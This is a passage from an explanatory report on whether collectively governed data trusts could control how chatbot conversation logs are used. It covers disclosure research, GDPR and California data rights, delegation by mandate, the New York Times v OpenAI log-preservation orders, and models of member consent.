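# Can collectively governed data trusts control how AI conversation logs are used?

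## What AI conversation logs contain and what a data trust is

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. The company that runs a chatbot, here called the provider, stores users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A conversation log (also "chat log" or "transcript") consists of these messages and replies, any files the user uploads, and the user's account details. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

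A data trust is an arrangement in which trustees manage data, or legal rights over data, for a group of people to whom they owe loyalty. Advocates see it as a way to give users leverage they lack individually over a company that holds the records of millions. Data trusts were not designed for chatbots, and whether they can cover chatbot logs depends a good deal on what the logs are and who physically holds them.

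### From a message to a record

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is ten weeks pregnant and that her partner has started drinking again. She attaches a photograph of a lab report and asks whether her blood test result should worry her. The message and photograph go to the provider's servers, where the model generates a reply. The provider saves both sides of the exchange with a conversation identifier and the time of each message, and links the record to her account.

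The provider uses the log to run the service, for instance to show her the conversation again the next day. Its staff or contractors may also read the log. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading developers' privacy policies, covers this practice. The provider may train a model on the log by adjusting the model's internal numbers, after which nobody can simply remove her message. It may use the log for targeting, choosing which advertisement, offer or message she sees. It may pass the log to researchers or publish it in a dataset, usually after removing names and other identifiers. A court may order the provider to keep the log or hand it over. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, does not protect chatbot conversations as it protects clinical records. She might like the saved history, tolerate the research and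 hate the advertising, but all three use the same log.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the complete archives that users can export from ChatGPT. Besides the conversation text, the archives included names, email addresses and access tokens (codes that let software into an account) before the researchers cleaned them. They also included "memory" entries, short notes about the user that ChatGPT saves and consults in later conversations. Of the 7,051 notes examined, from 766 users, about 41% held health information, and in 95% of cases the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything.

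Zaman and Hoque got the 95% figure by searching the message just before each note for phrases such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for typing errors. This measures whether people asked for a note but gives little evidence of whether they knew about it, since ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it saves a memory. OpenAI has since moved to a newer system that builds its notes from many conversations in the background. The notes still matter for any trust because some of them turned a passing complaint, such as a cough, into a standing fact about the person. A trust with authority only over transcripts would not control these summaries, and a short summary is probably more useful to an advertiser than months of chat.

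### What people tell chatbots

The best evidence of what people disclose comes from the logs themselves, because people remember and report their disclosures poorly. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated in February 2026. These appear to be the same pool of donors that Zaman and Hoque used. An AI model classified 1.24 million user messages and flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. The table gives the largest categories and the most intimate ones. Its last column multiplies each category's share by 34.5% to give its share of all messages.

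| What the message disclosed | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location and movements | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Sex and dating | 1.7% | 0.6% |
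| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Roughly one message in thirteen is about mood, family, health or sex. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's sample had sent 427 messages, which at that average rate would include more than thirty on these topics.

Counting by conversation gives a larger number. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. They scored two thirds of those as low privacy risk, such as when a user gave their age to ask a fitness question. About 8% of the health conversations, or some 3,100, touched on mental illness, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use. The conversations that would worry most people are therefore under 2% of the total, so the one-in-five figure is accurate but loose.

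The donors may also be unrepresentative. Three quarters were under 35, two thirds were men, and people with a great deal to hide had good reason not to volunteer. European data on what conversations contain are similar, though. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used ChatGPT data that 300 users obtained through their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Personal data appeared in 51% of their conversations about health and more than half of those about mental health.

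Evidence from the United States comes mostly from surveys. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose, and 18% did so to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Among the health users, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing their own details, 26% were not too or not at all comfortable, and most of the rest were in between.

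Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary widely. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew put it at one adult in ten, while a George Mason University survey of 507 adults found 53.6%, as Open Minds reported in *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since the George Mason survey covered "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", which is broader than "emotional support". *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 26% of 300 American ChatGPT users had used it for mental health support. Pew's figure works out at about one chatbot user in five, which is close to that, so the George Mason figure looks like the outlier.

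People disclose so much to chatbots partly because talking to one does not feel like talking to a company. LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) were comfortable asking chatbots for support partly because it felt more private than talking to a person. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when the chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy.

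### What people think happens to it

Many users don't know how chatbot providers handle their conversations. In *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT in connection with their work, 90% of participants mistakenly believed that their personal information would be anonymised. Most participants in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) had never heard that ChatGPT let them opt out of having their conversations used for training. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) found that people who turned to chatbots for their mental health were largely unaware of how providers process, store or share what they wrote.

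However, some people use chatbots even though they suspect that their data will be kept or shared. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a small interview study about sexual and reproductive health, fifteen women (most of the sample) assumed that the company would keep copies of their data even after they deleted it. Eight thought that their chats might reach the government or the police. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, participants who knew more about data practices were likewise not reliably more worried or more careful. If this pattern holds beyond small samples, better privacy notices will change little, and there is a case for handing decisions about data to someone whose job is to make them.

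Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 ChatGPT users to each judge thirty short scenarios in which someone obtained their conversations. The scenarios varied at random in who received the data, for what purpose, in which country, which conversations were involved, whether the person had consented, and whether the data had been anonymised or stripped of identifying details. Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made a detectable difference. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect, nor did whether the purpose was research or advertising. One reading is encouraging for data trusts, since they offer a way to ask users properly for permission. Another, which Tran and colleagues raise themselves, is that people objected to all the sharing, whoever did it. If so, trustees representing such users could permit few uses of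 their data.

### Trusts, cooperatives and other intermediaries

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) bases the data trust on British trust law, in which one person manages something for the benefit of others and a court can hold that person to it. Members transfer their data rights, or the benefit of those rights, to a trustee, who exercises the rights on their behalf and may negotiate for them as a group. The trustee has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act only in the members' interest. Members can be closely involved in decisions or leave them largely to the trustee.

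In a data cooperative, the people who pool their data own and run the organisation. Data intermediaries stand between people and those who use their data. They include data trusts, data cooperatives and companies that manage people's data permissions for a fee.

| | Who decides | Who owes what to whom | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the purposes the trust was set up for | Trustees owe members loyalty, and a court can enforce it | On the terms of the trust's founding document |
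| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, or a board they elect | The board answers to the members who elected it | Members join voluntarily and can resign |
| Commercial intermediary | Its owners and managers | Whatever the contract and the law require | By cancelling the contract |

Leaving any of these ends the body's authority to act for a person in future, but it does not retrieve data that others already have.

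These labels are used loosely in practice. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, writes that the term "data trust" entered British policy in 2017 as a name for agreements under which organisations exchange data, with no trustee in the legal sense. His example is the Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust, which governs how an American hospital group shares information internally and with outside partners. Classifications of the field also differ. Researchers with the Mozilla Foundation collected 110 initiatives and proposed seven overlapping categories, while Micheli and colleagues reviewed 173 publications and settled on four models: data sharing pools, data cooperatives, public data trusts and personal data sovereignty. Duncan also has four, but his are trusts, cooperatives, data unions and decentralised autonomous organisations.

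For chat logs, the most useful distinction in Duncan's paper applies across all of these names. Some intermediaries act as brokers, negotiating limits on how a company uses data without ever holding it. Others build their own storage and keep the data themselves. Either kind might call itself a trust, but the two would face very different problems with a company like OpenAI.

### The biobank as a precedent

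The closest older institution is the biobank, a collection of biological samples and health data kept for many future studies. UK Biobank, among the largest, recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Like a store of chat logs, a biobank holds intimate material whose value lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet. Biobanks commonly ask for broad consent, one agreement at the start that covers a wide range of later research, and an access committee then approves or refuses each request.

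A biobank differs from an AI provider in two ways. People join a biobank to contribute to research, whereas the woman with the blood test wanted an answer. A biobank is also the custodian of its collection, so outsiders who want the data have to ask for it, but an AI provider already has the logs and is the party that most wants to use them.

### Why one person's choice misses part of the harm

Privacy law mostly treats data as a matter between a person and a company, and gives the person rights to consent, object or delete. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in 2021 that this addresses the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data, but leaves out the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data links by some shared feature. Companies collect data about one person largely to draw conclusions about others who resemble them, and to act on those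 conclusions. Duncan similarly argues that data collectors usually care about the crowd, and can infer the habits of someone who opts out from those of similar people who did not. Economists call this effect a data externality.

An advertising system trained on thousands of conversations like the pregnant woman's could learn which questions tend to come from women in early pregnancy, then identify another woman who never mentions being pregnant. Refusing to let her own conversations be used would protect this second woman only a little if the other users agreed. The provider's records also show that the first woman's partner drinks, though nobody asked him whether they could include this. When participants in *I had nobody to turn to* considered taking relationship problems to a chatbot, their worry shifted towards the other person's privacy.

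To test how much can be inferred from conversation logs, Zaman and Garimella removed every message that their model, Meta's Llama 3.3, had flagged as an explicit self-description. They then asked the same model to guess each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards both correct guesses and complete coverage. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. Some guesses were easy, such as identifying Brazilians by their Portuguese, and the age result is weak. But the model had never been trained on these donors, so it was applying patterns from other people's writing, and it misjudged people who did not fit them. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions,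 and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right bracket.

The relational argument only partly supports data trusts, though, because a trust answers to its members and its decisions can also harm people outside it. If pregnant users formed a trust and sold permission to train an advertising system on their logs, some of the harm would fall on pregnant women outside the trust, who had no vote. The argument therefore favours decisions by everyone affected, and a legislature has a better claim to make those than a membership body does. Viljoen herself prefers democratic institutions. The argument also does little for a member who wants her own secrets kept whatever the majority decides. Individual refusal is a suitable protection against the exposure of a secret, but inference about strangers needs a collective decision, and chat logs raise both problems.

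### Four powers, and two copies of the log

In this report, a body controls a use of conversation logs if it can permit the use, refuse it, check what was actually done, and impose a consequence for a breach. A trust acting for the pregnant woman might permit a university study of how chatbots answer questions about pregnancy and refuse the use of her logs for advertising. To enforce its decisions, it would need some way to see inside the provider's systems and a penalty for breaches, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of access to members' data.

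Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had run for generations. The ones that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, and harsher penalties for more serious offences. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses her principles to classify collective bodies for AI, and treats monitoring as the ability to audit where data came from and how a model behaves. This is a reasonable adaptation, but nobody outside an AI provider can inspect a training run the way a farmer can walk along a canal and see who is taking too much water.

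How many of the four powers a trust could hold also depends on which copy of the log it deals with. Users can export a copy of their logs and give it to others, but the provider keeps the original. A trust that collects exported copies can exercise all four powers over them directly, because researchers must get them from the trust. When donors uploaded their archives to Zaman and Hoque, the researchers removed identifiers and analysed the text offline, on a model they ran themselves. Those precautions did not affect the records OpenAI kept. Training, advertising and court orders all involve the original, so a trust can influence those uses only through law, contract or pressure on the provider.

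## How a trust could get legal authority over members' logs

A provider has little reason to follow a trust's decisions about the original logs unless the trust has some legal power to back them. Ownership would be a difficult basis for that power, because English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property and a chat log doesn't fit ownership well. The woman with the blood test wrote half of hers, the model produced the rest, and it also contains information about her partner's drinking. European law gives people rights against whoever holds data about them, and the best-known proposal for data trusts would pool those rights.

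### Pooling rights under a trustee

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes that members vest their data rights in a trustee, who would be bound by the trust's written terms and by a fiduciary duty.

That duty is stricter than an ordinary duty of care. Someone with a duty of care can avoid liability by taking reasonable precautions, but a trustee has to put the members first and may not profit beyond a fee. If a member sues, the trustee has to prove that she acted loyally, and a court can step in if she did not.

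The American legal scholar Jack Balkin had suggested instead that the companies holding the data accept fiduciary duties themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence reject this because a company also has a duty to its shareholders to earn as much as it can from the data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. The comparison fits a chatbot provider that sells advertising rather well, and this conflict of interest is the main reason for wanting a separate trustee.

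Delacroix and Lawrence also want many trusts with different policies. One might open its members' health data to researchers, while another might look for the highest payment or share almost nothing. Members could switch as their views changed. This requires that members can move their data and that trustees can withdraw it from a company whose conduct they dislike. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that European law only partly provides for either.

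### What a member can hand over

A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that data cannot be the subject of a trust because it is not property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that the trust would hold rights, not data. Solicitors' client accounts already work this way, since the solicitor holds a claim against a bank in trust for the clients. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that some rights, such as a licence to practise dentistry, are too personal to be held in trust.

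One argument for data trusts relies partly on a boxing case, *Don King Productions v Warren*, to show that a right can be held in trust even if its holder cannot transfer it. Frank Warren, a promoter, had contracts with boxers that he could not assign, and the court found that he held their benefit on trust for his partnership with Don King. The case supports data trusts less than it seems to, because Warren, the trustee, already had the rights. In a data trust, the member has the rights, so the trustee still needs a legal instrument that lets her act.

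The simplest instrument is a mandate, under which members keep their data rights and authorise the trustee to use them in their name. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence thought the GDPR did not allow this for the rights that matter most. Article 80 lets a person mandate a non-profit body to complain to a regulator, go to court and, where national law allows, claim compensation, but it does not mention access, erasure or portability. They concluded that legislators would have to act, and argued that a national law allowing such mandates would probably not breach EU law.

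Delacroix later co-wrote a more optimistic paper, *Intermediating data rights exercises* (Giannopoulou, Ausloos, Delacroix and Janssen, 2022). It argues that people can already mandate others to exercise their data rights while keeping the rights themselves, which remain inalienable. Ordinary contract law and fiduciary duties supply most of the rules. The paper also notes that the GDPR does not spell out such mandates, so their boundaries are unclear, and that members are vulnerable to the intermediary as well as to the company. Sakimura (2024), summarising the paper, says the delegation must therefore be clear and specific and have institutional oversight. A tick-box that hands a trustee "all my data rights" would be a poor way to delegate them.

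In the EU, members appear able to give a trust a mandate to exercise their GDPR rights, but not to transfer those rights outright. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the 2020 draft of the EU's Data Governance Act, which regulates data intermediaries, stated that only the individual could exercise GDPR rights and that nobody could delegate them to a data cooperative. The Data Trusts Initiative's *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act* replied that a trust need not require any transfer, because its founders can design it so that members may take their rights back. The final Act dropped the sentence against delegation, but its recitals still describe the rights as personal ones that people cannot waive.

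A mandate is enough for most of what a trustee would want to do, but it weakens her bargaining position. A member can revoke it at any time, and the provider knows he can also accept its new terms the day after the trustee has refused them.

Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, and doubt about mandates has practical consequences there. The UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) reports that most of the 59 responses to a call for evidence described the law as unclear, particularly on delegation. Some data holders use the uncertainty to turn requests away, according to the government's consultation paper *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (June 2026). Its options include amending the UK GDPR to let third parties exercise people's data rights, and a scheme requiring companies to accept requests from authorised intermediaries. The EU's system for registering intermediaries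 is already based on the assumption that third parties can exercise these rights.

A mandate to refuse uses of members' logs is easier to defend legally than a mandate to permit them. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. Delacroix and Lawrence hope for large pools of data that trustees have "pre-authorised" on members' behalf, but if a trustee agrees to a research project that a member has never heard of, it is doubtful that the member has given informed consent. Vogel (2022), in *Stretching the Limit, The Functioning of the GDPR's Notion of Consent*, describes the Data Governance Act as trying to increase the flow of data to industry while promising undiminished protection for individuals. That tension would affect a trustee who permits uses much more than one who only objects to them.

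### What each right does to a chat log

**Access.** The pregnant woman, or a trustee with her mandate, can demand a copy of the personal data that the provider holds about her, including her conversations and any notes or labels derived from them, such as a memory entry recording her pregnancy. The provider must also disclose its purposes and the recipients, or types of recipient, of the data. It can choose the format, so the copy may be hard to process. The "download my data" button may not satisfy this right. In a case about Uber drivers, a Dutch court found that such tools covered less than the law requires. Access is the only one of the five rights that helps a trust check what a provider does, but the trustee receives the provider's own account and cannot verify it from outside.

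**Portability.** Under this right, the provider must supply the data in a structured, machine-readable form, and send it straight to another service where this is technically feasible. The right covers only data that the person provided and that the provider processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Her messages and the photograph of the lab report qualify. It is debatable whether the chatbot's replies do, and conclusions that the provider drew about her do not. Portability is usually a one-off transfer. Delacroix and Lawrence imagined trustees' software fetching data in milliseconds, but the law gives companies a month to respond.

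The EU's Digital Markets Act requires only designated "gatekeepers" to provide continuous, real-time access to data, and only for their designated services. The UK consultation paper lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

**Erasure** removes the log from the provider's store when, for example, the provider no longer needs it or relied on consent that the user has since withdrawn. Wide exceptions cover research, legal claims and cases where the provider can show an overriding legitimate interest. Erasure does not undo past training or reach copies that other people lawfully hold for their own purposes, though the provider must normally tell recipients about the erasure.

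**Objection.** An objection stops a use of the log but lets the log stay, which is probably what a member who likes her saved history would want. She can object when the provider relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company process data without consent if its interests outweigh the person's. She has to give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If the use is direct marketing, she needs no reasons and the provider must always stop.

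**Withdrawal of consent.** If the provider relied on consent, a member can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make the provider's earlier use of her logs unlawful.

A trustee who wants to stop training therefore has to know which legal ground the provider has chosen. If the provider relies on consent, members can withdraw it without giving reasons. If it relies on legitimate interests, they must object, and the provider can contest the objection. The GDPR forbids using health data without explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions, so a trustee for pregnant users would have a better case than one for people who mainly ask for help with spreadsheets.

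### What happens when the trustee writes

A provider that receives a request has to confirm receipt and verify the person's identity, according to *How to Manage My Data?* (2024). It then has to comply or give its reasons for refusing. It has one month to do so, and can take two more if the request is complex or there are many of them. When a third party makes the request, the provider can also ask for evidence that it is authorized to act for the person. The UK's data protection regulator has advised that the third party is responsible for supplying this evidence, such as a written authority or a power of attorney.

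*Amplifying Privacy* (Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier, 2021) reports a trial of the procedure in the Netherlands between June and October 2018, just after the GDPR took effect. Ten volunteers signed forms that let a researcher request their data from 116 organisations. Each volunteer consented separately for each organisation and had a project mailbox where they could watch the correspondence or take it over. The response rate was 81%, about the same as in studies where people wrote for themselves or with help. After accounting for late and poor answers, the researchers found that 51% of the organisations had complied. The average in earlier studies was 33%, but the new law could explain the improvement as well as delegation could.

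Many of the organisations disputed that delegation was lawful, and the researcher often had to quote the Dutch Civil Code before they accepted it. Many wanted more proof of identity than the identity cards and signed forms. A few contacted the volunteers directly and pleaded with them to withdraw. Contrary to what the researchers expected, smaller organisations handled the requests better than large ones, which is a discouraging sign for requests to large companies such as OpenAI.

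The pilot had only ten participants, all of them friends, family or friends of friends of the researcher. But nothing suggests that only they faced obstruction. Seven years later, British respondents told the government of similar difficulties. They also cited a larger example of delegation, Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers and has sent thousands of access requests on their behalf. The companies' argument has some merit too. Someone with a forged mandate could obtain a stranger's entire chat history, so careful checks by the provider also protect users.

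Even a trustee who holds members' legal rights may be unable to change the settings in their accounts. Many controls over chat logs, such as ChatGPT's opt-out from training, are settings that users change after logging in. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a platform can meet its data portability duties and still ban software that operates accounts for users. A provider could then respond to the trustee's request by directing each member to the settings page, leaving members to act individually.

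### California's agents and its deletion platform

The California Consumer Privacy Act expressly lets a resident authorise any person or company to submit requests as their agent, whereas European law leaves this to interpretation. The business may ask the agent for proof of permission, and may ask the resident to verify their identity and confirm that they gave permission. The UK government notes in its consultation paper that California does not accredit agents, so a data trust could start work there without waiting for accreditation.

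But the agent can exercise only narrower rights than a European trustee. Californians can see, correct and delete their data, stop a business from selling or sharing it, and limit some uses of sensitive data. They have no general right, like the European one, to object to a company's own internal uses. An agent could therefore ask a provider to delete a member's logs, but could not use an objection to make it keep the logs and stop training on them. The right to delete also has exceptions, including one that protects free speech.

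The state's Delete Act of 2023 goes further for one industry. Through a single platform called DROP, a resident can tell every registered data broker to delete their records. The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests that August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and face a penalty of $200 a day for each request they ignore. For the people it helps, the platform is better than any mandate because there is no letter to dispute or trustee to pay.

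The platform does not cover a chatbot provider's own logs because the Act defines a data broker as a business that sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. ChatGPT's users have accounts with OpenAI and type their messages to it. If a company bought details drawn from chats and resold them, the platform could cover that company, but a deletion request would not affect the original log. Extending the Act to providers would take a new statute, which would also need to offer a narrower option than deletion, since many users want to keep their history.

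### A hundred thousand members write to one provider

Suppose a European trust has 100,000 members who all use the same chatbot. They instruct the trustee to request copies of their logs and to object to the use of those logs for training.

The trustee first needs 100,000 signed mandates that name the provider and list the rights she may use. She also has to link each mandate to the right account. Collecting identity cards, as the Dutch pilot did, would create a target for thieves. Having the provider ask each member to confirm inside the chatbot would be safer, though some members would never respond. In OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign that encouraged people to request their credit files, only 4,000 of 30,000 requests ended with a completed file shared with the project. At that rate the trustee would receive about 13,000 archives. OpenSCHUFA's participants had to request and share their files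 themselves, so she would probably do better, but she should not plan on 100,000.

Asghari and colleagues spent an average of 1.5 hours of researcher time on each request. At that rate, 100,000 requests would take 150,000 hours, or nearly ninety people working full time for a year. But most of their time went on arguing with different organisations, and a trust would be dealing with a single provider. If the provider accepts a standard file of requests and the trustee's staff spend one minute on each, the total is about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. Standards for such exchanges are limited. *How to Manage My Data?* mentions the Data Rights Protocol, a common format for requests and responses, which does not cover all the GDPR rights. The staff time needed therefore depends almost entirely on whether the provider cooperates. The Dutch figure of 51% does not help predict that,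 because a single provider will tend to treat all the mandates alike.

The provider would probably have three months to answer a request this large. The table lists what existing EU law would then require it to do.

| What the trustee wants | What already binds the provider | What needs a contract or a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the logs and of notes about members | The right of access | A continuous feed of new conversations |
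| Files that another service can read | Portability, for data that members provided | The same format for replies and inferences |
| No training on members' logs | Objection or withdrawal of consent, depending on the provider's legal ground | A block that covers every new member automatically |
| Evidence that training stopped | A duty to state its purposes and recipients | Inspection of the training systems |
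| A consequence for a breach | Regulators' fines, court orders and compensation | A fixed penalty payable to the trust |
| Negotiation over future terms | Nothing | Everything |

Objecting to training would cause the most trouble. If the provider relies on legitimate interests, each member must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the provider could reply that 100,000 identical letters don't do this. The trustee could group members who share a reason, such as pregnancy or a mental illness, and write a proper argument for each group, but this would undermine their privacy by telling the provider which members have sensitive conditions. If the provider already offers everyone an opt-out, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the trustee could more sensibly ask it to apply that setting in bulk, though the law would not clearly require it to.

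If the provider refuses, the trustee can complain to a regulator or sue in the members' names, but Article 80 restricts this role to non-profit bodies that have public-interest objectives and work on data protection. A trust set up to get its members the highest price for their logs would probably not qualify. Members could still complain individually.

So the trustee can get copies and, with some effort, stop some uses. She cannot make the provider negotiate with her, and the rights do not let her take part in its decisions about everyone else's logs. Delacroix and Lawrence expect bargaining power to grow as more people join, until users state which trust they belong to and companies treat their data accordingly. No current law requires companies to do that.

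### Why a trust cannot keep logs out of court

A provider that agreed to everything on the trustee's list would still have to obey court orders. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on Times articles without permission. The case later came to involve the private conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with it.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected, arguing among other things that the order conflicted with the GDPR. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections and noted that OpenAI's own terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons, according to the technology news site Dataconomy.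 In June Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused one ChatGPT user's request to intervene. A trustee might argue better than a lone user but would be making the same request.

OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended when a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York signed the parties' *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) on 9 October. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for data from 26 September onwards. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that logs already saved stayed under preservation unless they came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Output from certain accounts agreed by the two sides also stayed under preservation. The exemption for European conversations is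 the nearest thing in this litigation to a success for users' rights, but it depended on where people lived, and no trustee acted for them.

The dispute then turned to how many logs the plaintiffs could read. They had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' works and hand over only those. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). The court considered conversations unrelated to the news relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' articles.

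Stein called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but found that three safeguards protected them well enough: the sample was small compared with the billions of logs available, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That reasoning would also apply to members of a trust. Removing identifying details is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because Zaman and Garimella's model could infer a lot about users even from conversations in which they didn't explicitly describe themselves.

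The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). That period ended six months before the preservation order, so presumably most of these were conversations that users had left in their accounts. A trustee could have helped by requesting erasure while the provider was still free to delete them. Once a preservation order is in force, such a request comes too late, and the GDPR exempts data needed for a legal claim from erasure.

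In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, report that OpenAI had only recently discovered them, and that the parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference. Nobody at such a conference specifically represents the users. By July the news organisations were asking the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting logs, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Whether or not the accusation is justified, it gives every provider a reason to delete less. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

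A contract could protect members slightly better if the provider promised to warn the trustee of any demand for their logs where the law allows it, to oppose broad demands, and to keep logs for a shorter time. The provider would still have to obey court orders. So would the trustee, because a fiduciary duty to members does not create the kind of legal privilege that protects what people tell their lawyers. If she had collected the 100,000 archives, litigants could demand them from her as well. A trustee who only wants to exercise members' rights would therefore do better not to hold copies of the logs.

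## How members would decide, and how many take part

A trustee with 100,000 mandates still has to find out what the members want. Some would let a university study how chatbots answer questions about pregnancy, others would refuse, and most have probably never thought about it. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, and how their participants acted when offered a say is the closest guide to how members of a chat-log trust would behave.

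### Turning wishes into an instruction

Traditionally, researchers ask for consent to one study at a time, after describing its aims, methods and risks. Many biobanks instead use broad consent, which gives people only a rough outline of what they are agreeing to, as Wiertz and Boldt (2022) explain in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*. Under broad consent, a member of a chat-log trust might tick a box that lets the trustee release her logs for any health research an access committee approves. This would take her a minute and leave the trustee wide discretion, perhaps wider than European law accepts. Under dynamic consent, she would set her choices in an online account and could change them later.

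Both methods produce a separate instruction for each person, so the pregnant woman's logs can go into the university study while her neighbour's stay out. But some questions need one answer for the whole trust, such as whether to sign a contract with the provider and on what terms.

Cooperatives usually settle such questions by giving each member one vote, while some newer bodies weight votes by how many tokens a member holds. Turnout in large member-owned bodies such as credit unions is usually low. If one in ten of the 100,000 members voted and 60% of those voters favoured a deal with an advertiser, 6,000 people would have decided for everyone. A quorum would prevent that, but it could stop the trust from deciding anything.

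A vote cannot give consent on behalf of outvoted members, because consent under the GDPR belongs to the individual. A trust could sensibly use votes to limit what its trustee may permit, and let each member refuse any use within those limits.

Members can also elect a board and let it decide the details. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this at three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each organisation assembled 400 annotated photographs to improve how AI image generators portray its community, and a project lead at each made all the final decisions about the photographs. The researchers interviewed the leads about how their organisations reach decisions and ran a webinar on copyright. The organisations then adapted clauses from the standard Creative Commons copyright licences to state which uses they allowed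 and which sectors they excluded.

The arrangement relied heavily on trust and long acquaintance, and two of the three leads belonged to the community they represented. A board elected by 100,000 strangers would start without these ties. Even in these small organisations, people worried about how anyone would monitor and enforce the licences.

A citizens' jury is a few dozen people, drawn by lot to resemble the membership, who spend several days hearing witnesses and then recommend an answer. Juries suit contested questions better than routine approvals. A trust might ask one whether anyone may ever use conversations about suicidal feelings to train a system that detects crises. Drawing lots avoids leaving the decision to the keenest members, though people can still decline to serve. Juries cost a lot per question, and a trustee has to follow their advice only if the trust's founding document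 requires it.

### How dynamic consent works

*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that grew out of a 2008–2012 project with three Oxford biobanks. Participants still join in the ordinary way, ideally after talking to someone face to face. They then get a secure web page where they can see how researchers are using their samples and data, read about new studies and answer surveys.

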